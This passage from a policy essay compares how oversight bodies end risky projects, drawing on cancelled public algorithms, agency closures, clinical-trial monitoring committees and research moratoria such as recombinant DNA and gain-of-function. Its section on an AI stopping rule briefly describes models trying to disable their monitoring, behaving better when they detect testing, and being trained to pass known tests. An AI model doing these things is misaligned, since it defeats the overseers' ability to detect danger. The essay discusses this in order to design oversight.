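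The Participation Council had opposed Smart Check from the start, but the project ended only after the pilot failed. The council's objections may have made it harder for Groot Wassink to ask for another attempt. He was also in a far easier position than OpenAI's directors, because the city did not yet depend on the system, it had no investors to repay, and its caseworkers could go on reviewing applications as before. An oversight body that wants a real choice about ending a project would do well to ask for a limited pilot like this one before staff and customers depend on the result.

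### Studies of many cancelled systems

Researchers have collected cases like Amsterdam's to find out why organisations give up on AI and other automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand, Sander and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, identifies 61 systems that public bodies cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The systems had purposes such as detecting welfare fraud, protecting children and predicting crime. The reasons for cancelling them included doubts inside the agency about whether a system worked, criticism from campaigners and the press, and legal action. Several of these often applied to the same system.

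Johnson, Moharana, Harrington and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, looked for a common process instead. They analysed 40 cases in which an organisation stopped designing, developing or using an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. They found six phases, which can repeat:

1. Discovery: somebody notices a possible harm.
2. Diagnosis: people work out what is causing it.
3. Dissemination: they tell others, often through the press.
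4. Dialogue: critics and the organisation argue about what to do.
5. Decision: the organisation decides whether to give up the algorithm.
6. Death: it actually stops using it.

An oversight body could help in any of these phases, but the process can run without one. Axon's board mattered most in the third, when its members' resignations drew attention to the drones. The last two phases are separate because an organisation can announce that it is ending a project and then fail to do so, which means somebody has to check that the project has ended.

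No oversight body in the cases above used a formal power to end a project permanently. OpenAI's old board dismissed a chief executive and had to take him back, and the safety committee delayed releases. Axon's board resigned, and the company announced a pause. An elected official ended Smart Check, and Google's council never gave any advice. The two collections do not provide a reliable percentage of projects ended by oversight bodies, because an ending with four causes cannot be credited to one of them.

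Even with a perfect list of causes, an oversight body could not work out how likely it is to succeed, because both collections contain only systems that ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers had objected to 30 of 60 cancelled systems and to 300 of 600 systems that continued. About 9% would have ended both among the systems they opposed and among those they did not, so their objections would have made no difference.

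The collections could also make oversight look weaker than it is. Researchers mostly find cases through news reports, court records and official documents. If an internal committee persuades managers to drop a project early, the case may not appear in any of these sources. The reasons organisations give in public for dropping projects are also unreliable, since an agency may blame a system's cost rather than admit that the system was unfair.

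Most of the public systems in these studies were tools that an agency could replace with its earlier methods, such as using caseworkers. A company that only builds AI has no earlier methods to return to, so its managers have more reason to resist ending a project. An oversight body's opposition would therefore probably be less effective there than at a public agency.

A better study would start with every project that a set of oversight bodies reviewed, record which ones they opposed, and follow all of them for several years. OpenAI could contribute to such a study. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose in its annual report when and how the safety committee has required changes or held back a model. If the company also listed the requests that managers refused, outsiders could begin to judge how much power the committee has when managers disagree with it.

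## Whether endings follow the evidence

Political scientists have tracked hundreds of public agencies from creation to closure, and medical researchers have counted how many clinical trials stop early and why. Unlike the collections of cancelled AI systems, these studies include agencies and trials that continued as well as those that ended.

Politicians decide whether to close an agency, often without an agreed measure of whether it works. In many clinical trials, by contrast, an independent committee compares the results with a rule that the researchers wrote before they enrolled anyone.

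### How long government agencies last

In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside American cabinet departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of 421 agencies, only 27 had disappeared, which fitted the common belief that agencies almost never close. But Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's method favoured durable agencies because it missed any that were created and closed between those two years, such as one created in 1930 and closed in 1950.

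Lewis instead used the US Government Manual, an official directory that lists closed agencies. He identified 426 agencies created since 1946 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. (He gives this as 62%, but the figures work out at 59%.)

Many of these agencies' functions continued after the agencies ended. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its functions ended with it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

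Lewis then looked for what raised an agency's risk of ending in a given year if it had survived until then. That risk was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It more than tripled if one party had controlled both Congress and the White House when the agency began and the other party now controlled both. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The American AI institute is in the more vulnerable group because the Commerce Department set it up itself.

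Political parties may close each other's agencies because they draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Around 1950, congressional investigators found that outsiders had influenced loans by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties accepted that there was a problem, but most Democrats wanted to reorganise the agency and Republicans wanted to abolish it.

An agency can also suffer for producing evidence. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered some members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and had other political enemies too. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed it and gave its work to two other agencies. A government institute that tests AI models could face a similar risk if its findings embarrassed a company or a minister.

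### A model of learning from rare failures

Political turnover does not rule out learning, because politicians may also close agencies after finding out how badly they perform. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) modeled this process mathematically in *Political Learning from Rare Events*.

In one model, a politician creates an agency knowing only how much harm the average agency does, not how often this one will fail or go against her wishes. Failures are rare, and one or two might be bad luck, so she learns about the agency slowly. Closing it is expensive and practically irreversible.

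Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average agency causes 1 unit of losses a year and closing an agency causes 6. After four years, one agency has caused 11 units of losses, which is 7 more than average. This is already more than closing it would cause, but the politician should still wait if the agency may only have been unlucky. If waiting for more information is worth 2 units to her, she should close the agency once its excess losses reach 8.

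The model therefore predicts that the hazard rate will start near zero, because politicians have not yet learned anything about a new agency. The rate should rise as they identify the bad agencies, then fall because most of the remaining agencies are good. Some agencies never do enough harm to reach the limit, so they last indefinitely.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this prediction on a revised version of the earlier data, leaving out agencies that were meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 57% had ended by the close of 1997. The risk of ending peaked about five years after an agency was created, although some of their statistical methods put the peak as late as twelve years. They also found that the government closed fewer agencies when its deficit was high. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay and for replacing its services, although politicians often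 say they are doing it to save money.

The pattern fits the learning model but does not prove that evidence led to the closures. Carpenter and Lewis accounted for changes of party, which could also explain why new agencies are safe for the first few years. But their data did not include agencies' failures, and they did not test the model's prediction that closures come soon after visible failures.

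An AI oversight body should be careful about copying the politician's patience, for two reasons. First, an agency's tendency to fail never changes in the model, so a long good record is strong evidence in its favour. An AI project changes with every new AI model, so three safe years with weaker ones are much less evidence that the next will be safe. Second, the politician can survive any failure while she waits. If an AI project's next failure could be catastrophic, continuing may be as irreversible as closing, and waiting for more information is worth less.

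### Whether poor performance leads to closure

James, Petrovsky and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Politics of Agency Death*, a study of the executive agencies that carried out much of the British government's work between 1989 and 2012. These agencies had performance targets, so the researchers could compare how well each one performed with how long it lasted.

Agencies that performed worse against their targets were no more likely to be closed. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat less likely to be closed.

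Targets are an imperfect measure of an agency's worth. An agency could meet all its targets after the public had stopped needing it, and a minister would then be right to close it. But James and colleagues also found that replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. If ministers had been closing the worst agencies, the replacements should usually have performed better.

Party politics mattered less for another group of British bodies. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 agencies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, excluding the executive agencies in the other study. A change of governing party did not affect an agency's risk of ending, but agencies were more likely to end under right-wing governments and when government debt was high. Regulatory agencies were less likely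 to end, perhaps because abolishing a regulator makes a government's promises to investors and the public less believable.

Evidence sometimes contributes to a closure. Britain's Apple and Pear Research Council ended in 2003 after the industry shrank and a review criticised the council's performance. Another research body took over its work, so fruit growers still had a source of research and the government gave up little by acting on the review.

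Evidence seems to play some part in decisions to end agencies, but politicians can easily ignore it. They have no fixed point at which they must act, and a minister who closes a competent agency does not have to show that its replacement will be better.

### How a data monitoring committee works

Clinical trials separate the people who run a project from the people who judge its results. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes how a data monitoring committee does this. The committee usually includes doctors, statisticians and ethicists, and often a patient advocate. Its members should have no significant financial, personal or intellectual stake in the outcome.

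The committee typically meets two to four times a year. Each meeting starts with an open session, in which the researchers and the sponsor, who is responsible for the trial, report on recruitment, data quality and side effects. They leave before the closed session, in which a statistician shows the members the results for each treatment group, often labelled only "A" and "B". The members can find out which group is which if they need to.

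Ideally, nobody else sees these results while the trial is running, except the statistician who prepares them. A researcher who knew the drug was doing well might treat patients differently, and a sponsor who knew it was doing badly might change the trial to hide the problem.

After the closed session, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. It can recommend stopping because of harm, clear benefit or futility, which means the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if completed. Slow recruitment or new evidence from another trial can also be a reason to stop.

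The committee only makes recommendations, and the sponsor makes the final decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, has long described making these recommendations as the committee's main responsibility, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024). The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) also contains only non-binding recommendations.

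A monitoring committee therefore has less formal power than OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release. But the monitoring committee sees the evidence before the sponsor does. If it recommends stopping because patients are being harmed, a sponsor's decision to continue despite a written warning from independent experts would be hard to defend to patients or a court.

### A stopping rule over five looks

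A committee that checks results repeatedly has more chances to be misled by luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of concluding that a treatment works when it does nothing. If they check twice and use the 5% threshold each time, the risk rises above 8%. With four checks it is about 11%, according to simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 patients in each group, one treatment had succeeded 45 times and the other 29 times, which passed the ordinary threshold for statistical significance. By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the difference was no longer significant.

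The O'Brien–Fleming method, a widely used stopping rule, requires much stronger evidence at early checks than at later ones. It uses a statistic called Z, the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. Without early checks, a result passes the 5% threshold if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Dworkin and colleagues report that with five equally spaced checks, the cut-off at the final check is 2.04.

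*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the cut-off at each earlier look as the final cut-off divided by the square root of the share of data collected by then. At the first look, with 20% of the data, the cut-off is 2.04 ÷ √0.2, or 4.56.

The table applies the rule to an invented trial with 500 patients on a drug and 500 on a placebo, in which 30% of all patients die.

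| Patients per group so far | Cut-off for Z | Chance of a result this extreme if the drug does nothing | Deaths that would cross the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 | 45 on placebo, 15 on the drug |
| 200 | 3.23 | 1 in 800 | 75 on placebo, 45 on the drug |
| 300 | 2.63 | 1 in 120 | 105 on placebo, 75 on the drug |
| 400 | 2.28 | 1 in 44 | 135 on placebo, 105 on the drug |
| 500 | 2.04 | 1 in 24 | 165 on placebo, 135 on the drug |

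The gap needed to stop is about 30 deaths at every look. To reach it, the drug must have prevented two thirds of the deaths by the first look, but only about a fifth by the last. Under the ordinary threshold, a gap of 13 deaths would have been enough to stop at the first look.

These boundaries are mainly for deciding that a treatment works. Dworkin and colleagues stress the committee's judgement in deciding whether it harms, because a drug can cause too many kinds of damage for anyone to write a formula covering them all in advance. A committee can also recommend stopping for futility well before it has proof that the drug is worse than a placebo.

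This difference is useful for AI. A company that wants to release or resume work on a dangerous model is like a sponsor claiming that a drug works, so it should have to provide strong evidence. An oversight body that wants to pause the work should need less evidence, because proof of harm might come only after the harm has happened.

### How often trials stop early

Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues (2008), in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, searched eight major medical journals for randomised trials published between 2000 and 2005. Of the 1,772 trials they found, 586 reported using or planning interim analysis, which means looking at the results before a trial ends. Of those 586, 470 mentioned a monitoring committee.

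| Outcome | Trials | Share of the 586 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran to the planned end or longer | 457 | 78% |
| Stopped for benefit | 53 | 9% |
| Stopped for futility | 28 | 5% |
| Stopped for harm | 22 | 4% |
| Stopped for other reasons | 26 | 4% |

More than a fifth of these trials stopped early, so stopping was a normal outcome. A larger share of the agencies in Lewis's data ended, but he followed some of them for decades, so the rates are not comparable. The researchers gave benefit, harm or futility as the reason for stopping in 103 of the 129 trials that stopped early, and all three concern the trial's results.

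The review probably gives too favourable a picture, because researchers may never publish a trial that stopped early, or may publish it without the stopping rule they used. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* (Fernandes, van der Lee and Offringa, 2009) found that 22 of 32 children's trials that ended early reported no stopping guidelines set in advance. Current reporting standards tell researchers to explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, and to say why a trial ended (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*).

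In one of two stroke trials that Ciolino and colleagues describe, researchers in Brazil tested a procedure for removing blood clots and planned to include 690 patients. They stopped enrolling when the first interim analysis, after 174 patients, crossed the boundary for benefit. The same result would not have been enough to stop under the stricter O'Brien–Fleming rule. When they later analysed all 221 patients who had joined before enrolment stopped, the estimated benefit had hardly changed.

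The other trial tested intensive control of blood sugar and stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. About 20.5% of patients given intensive treatment had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% of those given standard care. The futility rule was not binding, so those in charge could have continued the trial if they had a good reason.

### Bias and changes to the rules

Stopping a trial early for benefit tends to exaggerate how well the treatment works. Results fluctuate, and a committee is more likely to stop a trial when they happen to be high, as *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* explains. Trials stopped early for benefit overestimate the relative benefit by about 30% on average, according to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*. If a drug really cuts deaths by 20%, an overestimate of that size would make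 the cut look like 26%.

*A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* warns that a trial stopped for futility may instead substantially underestimate a treatment's effect.

When an AI project stops because of alarming test results, those results may have been unusually bad by chance, so its overseers should expect later tests to look somewhat better. That improvement alone would not show that a fix had worked. Before work resumes, the overseers should ask for new tests rather than another review of the old ones.

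People can also change a trial's goal after seeing some of the results, which Tharmanathan and colleagues compare to switching a bet to the winning horse during a race. They found 28 trials with changes that could have biased the results. Most of these changes were to the number of patients, but a few were to what the trial measured.

One of them, CAPRICORN, tested the drug carvedilol in people with heart damage. The main outcome was originally death from any cause. After the monitoring committee noted fewer deaths than expected, the trial's steering committee added a second main outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions. It also lowered the significance threshold for deaths alone from 5% to 0.5%. The final p-value for deaths was 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. That result would have met the original threshold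 but missed the new one. The change worked against the drug, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on a rule changed during the trial.

### Commitment to a failing course

Monitoring committees also help because their members did not choose to start the trial. People who chose to start something may find it harder to stop, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment.

In 1976, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing up a company's research money. Some students first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others were told that somebody else had chosen. Each student then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and decided how much of another $20 million to give it. Students who had made the first choice and learned that the division had done badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups averaged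 between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

Later research suggests that the effect is real but depends on the situation. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found little sign of it in seven comparisons involving marketing decisions. In 2012, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled many studies and found that people tended to invest more in a failing course of action if they were responsible for starting it. Students deciding how to spend imaginary money risk nothing of their own, so we can learn little from the experiments about how strong the effect would be among executives with their careers and savings at stake.

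In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people committed less to a failing product when they had set a minimum target in advance, or when they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Both remedies would suit an AI oversight body. The body could write down what result would make it end the project, and an outside reviewer could check its reasoning without blaming it if ending the project later looked unnecessary.

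### What an AI stopping rule would need

An AI stopping rule needs a threshold that people can measure and agree on. "The model tries to disable its monitoring in more than 1% of test tasks" covers only one danger, but it is much clearer than "the model is too dangerous", which leaves the judgment entirely to the person applying it.

Even a clear threshold can cause false alarms if the company tests often. Suppose the company gives a model 200 test tasks every week and pauses training if the model tries to disable its monitoring in three or more of them. A model that does this in 0.5% of tasks on average, well below the 1.5% threshold, would still fail the test in about 8% of weeks. Over twelve weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%.

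Raising the threshold would let more dangerous models through, so a two-stage test is better. Failing the weekly test would only pause training, and the company would then run 2,000 new tasks. The model with the 0.5% rate would have less than a 1% chance of exceeding the limit again. A model with a true rate of 2% would fail the weekly test about three times in four, and would almost certainly fail the larger one.

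| Stage | Evidence needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly test | Weak | Training pauses |
| Larger test with new tasks | Strong | Training stays paused while the developers try to fix the model |
| Repeated failure after attempted fixes | Very strong | The project ends |

The data should also come from people who do not depend on the company. In a clinical trial, a statistician outside the research team prepares the results for the committee. An AI company could let an outside evaluator run the tests and send the results to the oversight body and the managers at the same time. The evaluator should keep some tasks secret so that developers cannot train the model to pass them. Even then, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

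AI tests also lack a natural placebo group. Patients on a drug and patients on a placebo differ mainly in their treatment, but no one can compare the harm that occurs with a company's new model to the harm that would have occurred without it. The closest substitute is an earlier model. OpenAI made such a comparison before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But comparing each model only with the last could miss a series of small declines, so the rule also needs a fixed limit.

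Finally, the people who apply the rule should lose nothing if the project stops. It is easy to pay them the same whatever they decide, but they may also want to defend their past decisions. A reviewer who has approved five models may not want to conclude that the sixth is dangerous for a reason that also applied to the first five. Replacing some reviewers regularly would help, although new ones would need time to learn how the company works.

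A sponsor also loses much less when a trial is stopped than an AI company does when its main project is stopped. A large drug company usually has other drugs to test. A company that only builds AI may have borrowed money and signed contracts assuming that the next model will sell, so it will look harder for a reason to reject its overseers' advice. An AI oversight body therefore needs the power to enforce a stop, which a monitoring committee usually doesn't need.

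### Stop conditions in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' own frameworks meet these requirements only in part.

| | Trial with a monitoring committee | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for a stop | A numerical boundary, or the committee's judgement about harm | A model reaching the "critical" level of a dangerous capability | Severe risk, if Anthropic is well ahead or its competitors are also containing the risk |
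| Who assesses the evidence | The committee, from an independent statistician's report | An internal advisory group | The company's experts, with outside review in some cases |
| Who decides | The sponsor | The company's leaders, overseen by the safety committee | The chief executive and another official, with the board and trust in some cases |
| What those deciding could lose | One trial | Sales, investment and their lead over rivals | Sales, investment and their lead over rivals |

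OpenAI defines its threshold in words, without a number. The critical level in hacking refers to "many" well-protected systems, so people could disagree about how many is enough. OpenAI did apply the threshold to Astra, somewhat to its own disadvantage, which suggests that a verbal threshold can work when the evidence is clear. But the company wrote its conditions for resuming work after the pause had begun, and researchers running a trial would have a hard time defending a boundary written after they had seen the results.

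At Anthropic, ambiguous tests of models' biological knowledge were one reason for dropping the commitment to pause. Unclear evidence has a different effect in a drug trial, where researchers who cannot show that a drug works cannot claim that it does, and may have to stop the trial for futility. A similar rule for AI would keep the pause in place until somebody produced better evidence of safety. It would also stop some safe models, perhaps for a long time, while less careful companies moved ahead.

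Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, said the company would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk threshold. To reach it, a model had to "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had listed. This made the threshold depend partly on what other tools could do. If a rival had already released a model that gave an attacker the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the attack.

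All three companies describe stopping work until the risk is under control, and none commits to ending a project for good after a particular result. They could add such a condition without predicting every danger. For example, a company could commit to abandoning a line of research if three successive sets of safeguards failed an outside test, and its oversight body could be empowered to enforce this. The number three would be somewhat arbitrary, like the 5% significance threshold in medicine, but the company would have chosen it before knowing which project it might have to give up.

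## Whether stopping research reduces the danger or moves it

The replacement argument assumes that others would take up most of the work if a careful developer stopped. Several times since 1974, either biologists or a government has tested this assumption by halting part of biological research.

Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, has said that a call for a moratorium raises hard questions about who has the authority to impose it, how they would enforce it, and how they would decide when to end it. She was discussing gene-edited babies in Scientific American's 2019 article *CRISPR-Edited Babies Arrived, and Regulators Are Still Racing to Catch Up*. To test the replacement argument, we also need to know what each halt covered and who kept working.

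### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971, the cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, and he worried that the bacteria could carry the viral DNA into people. Berg was indignant but dropped the experiment, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

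Other researchers soon made the technique much simpler. Scientists phoned Berg for materials, and he found that some had not thought about the risks of their experiments at all. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria.

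The eleven signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and they proposed an international meeting early the next year. They couldn't punish anyone who ignored the halt, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

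About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Some wanted to lift the halt without any rules. Lawyers warned that the scientists could be personally liable for an accident, and most of those present then voted to resume the work under strict precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, adopted interim rules at once and full guidelines in 1976.

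The guidelines gave each experiment a physical and a biological level of containment. The physical levels ran from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. The biological levels depended on how well the bacteria could survive outside the lab. At the middle level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, and companies followed them voluntarily. As researchers gained experience, the NIH relaxed the guidelines.

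The halt itself probably prevented little harm. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, concluded that the dangers had been close to non-existent, although the episode improved general laboratory safety. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the halt "a silly emotional response". That seems harsh, since nobody knew in 1974 how the altered bacteria would behave, and finding out more was worth a seven-month delay.

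It is less clear what the scientists would have done if the danger had been real. They had agreed to wait for a meeting, which is much easier than giving up a field. The guidelines did forbid a few experiments outright, but Grace also found that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's, and that a significant minority at Asilomar believed nobody should ever restrict science.

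### Why the halt could end safely

In *Trust in Science* (2017), the philosopher of science Stephan Guttinger attributes Asilomar's success to a two-step strategy, which he compares with the old ban on using electronic devices during take-off. Manufacturers could test whether the devices interfered with an aircraft on the ground with no passengers, without taking the risk the ban was meant to prevent.

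Scientists working on recombinant DNA could not study its hazards without risk, because any experiment involved live microbes that might escape. They therefore contained the microbes first, then studied the hazards inside containment. This approach works only if the containment holds and the experiments possible inside it can answer the safety question. Guttinger thinks the scientists largely met the first condition. He is less sure about the second, because critics still dispute whether contained experiments can establish how modified organisms behave outside.

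He argues that the strategy fails for heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that future generations inherit the change. Researchers can contain an edited embryo by never implanting it, and in its first days they can check whether the editing tool cut the DNA in the right place. But an edit might cause a disease that appears only in middle age. To rule that out, somebody would have to implant the embryo and follow the resulting person for decades, which the ban forbids.

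Researchers could test edits in animals first, as they do with new drugs. Guttinger accepts that this would help but points out that medicine still requires a final test in people. In drug trials, volunteers consent and researchers stop if the drug harms them, but an embryo can't consent, and nobody can stop the trial once a child is born. His argument therefore implies that safe research alone could never justify lifting a ban on heritable editing, and that somebody would eventually have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. It doesn't imply that scientists would break the ban.

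### The calls to stop heritable editing

In 2015, after the simple and precise gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 had spread quickly through biology, scientists called for a voluntary ban on heritable editing in patients. The ban did not cover laboratory work on embryos that were not implanted.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. China had rules against this but no penalties for breaking them. He claimed to have followed good-practice recommendations that American experts had published in 2017. In March 2019, China introduced fines and a five-year research ban for offenders.

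Some scientists also asked for a clearer halt. In March 2019, a group from seven countries proposed that governments voluntarily block all clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country that wanted to go ahead would give notice, discuss the plan publicly for about two years, and establish whether its people broadly agreed. In April, 62 scientists and industry representatives asked the US government to lead a binding global moratorium instead. Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, opposed a moratorium because she thought it would discourage discussion.

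The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in June 2019 that he intended to make more gene-edited babies. By October he had postponed the plan until he had approval from Russia's health ministry. This suggests that national regulators influenced him more than foreign scientists' appeals did, although he may also have wanted to avoid the condemnation that He Jiankui had faced.

In May 2025, several scientific organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. Bruce Levine, a gene therapy researcher, said that "we simply lack the tools to make it safe", in a statement republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. That October, MIT Technology Review reported that a new company called Preventive had raised $30 million to study how to make edited babies safely. Private investors can fund research that edits embryos, which the NIH cannot. Preventive's laboratory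 research did not break the moratorium, but its funding shows how a field can keep advancing towards the step that a moratorium forbids.

### Pausing dangerous virus research

Gain-of-function research alters viruses or other microbes in ways that can make them deadlier or more contagious, often to learn how natural strains might evolve. In 2012, after two studies produced bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, leading researchers in several countries voluntarily halted such experiments. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year. Forty of them then said work should restart in countries that had decided on criteria for it, so the halt did not end everywhere at once.

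The White House imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. The federal health office ASPR said the NIH had initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. The final number was 21, and ten received exceptions, according to TheBlaze (2017), citing The New York Times. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government had a framework for reviewing such work (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)).

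Scientific American knew of no researchers who had broken the pause, but whether anyone had depends on what the pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of such research, describes a dispute over experiments in China. Officials testified that the work did not meet the NIH's definition. Critics called that testimony false because some of the hybrid viruses later made specially bred mice sicker. Whatever the origin of the Covid-19 pandemic, the dispute shows that risky work can continue during a halt without anyone admitting to a breach if the people applying the definition read it narrowly.

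President Trump ordered a second pause in May 2025. He directed agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House 120 days to write a new policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) pointed out that federal rules generally don't cover privately funded research. Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed its deadline. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

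The United States Government (2026) turned part of its pause on high-risk life science research into a ban. It no longer funds research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one. An independent body reviews work that might fall under the ban. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose access to federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Projects that the NIH suspended in June 2025 were still on hold in August 2026, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

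A Chinese article on the policy, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported 40 suspended projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so the pause may have stopped useful work that posed little pandemic risk. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

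The policy also leaves several ways for the research to continue. The US government says it needs a new law to stop research that receives no federal money. Foreign governments can fund research that the US will not. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new microbes, remains legal unless it involves a country or organisation on a government list. Halting laboratory research could therefore push researchers to do more of their work on computers, where officials would find it harder to see.

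### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses mainly one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. It might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and making one may take another 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

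In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria (CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). Some of them had worked towards it, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the work. The group argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and asked funders not to support research with that goal. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said that nearly everyone agrees mirror life is "a very, very bad idea". But Ireland (2026) found in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving difficult.

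The main disagreement is about how early to stop. Mirror versions of single molecules might make good medicines, but the same research could bring a mirror organism closer. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and three colleagues (2025) objected to the way scientists were discussing a ban and wanted a more nuanced debate about these earlier technologies. Two of the five are synthetic biologists who work with such molecules. They have a stake in the research continuing, but they also understand better than most which steps are useful in themselves.

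The US policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. No government had passed a law against the research by September, according to 虎嗅网. The halt has held so far, but this is weak evidence that halts work, because nobody was able to make a mirror organism anyway. The halt also has the problem that Guttinger found in heritable editing. Researchers can study mirror molecules safely, but the most direct way to learn whether a mirror bacterium is dangerous would be to make one.

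### How the halts compare

| Halt | Who called it | Who could enforce it | What would lift it | Who kept going | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven researchers | Nobody formally | Better knowledge of the hazards, or containment | No known breaches | Containment rules from 1975 |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Leading flu researchers | Nobody formally | Debate and new safety measures | Other flu research | Restarted after a year, country by country |
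| US virus research, 2014 | US government | Federal funders | A review process | Ten exempted projects | Review framework in 2017 |
| US gain-of-function research, 2025 | US president | Federal funders | New rules | Privately funded work, legally | Partly became a funding ban in 2026 |
| Heritable editing, 2015 onwards | Scientists and professional bodies | National governments | Evidence of safety, public agreement or a fixed period | He Jiankui | No global agreement |
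| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Funders | Strong evidence that it is not extraordinarily dangerous | Research on mirror molecules | Still in force |

Four features seem to help a halt last. The first is that few people can do the work. In 1974, many of the leading researchers knew each other, and the people who called the halt included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had made the technique easy to use. David Baltimore, another signatory, put aside his research on polio. The signatories were asking others to make a sacrifice they had already made themselves.

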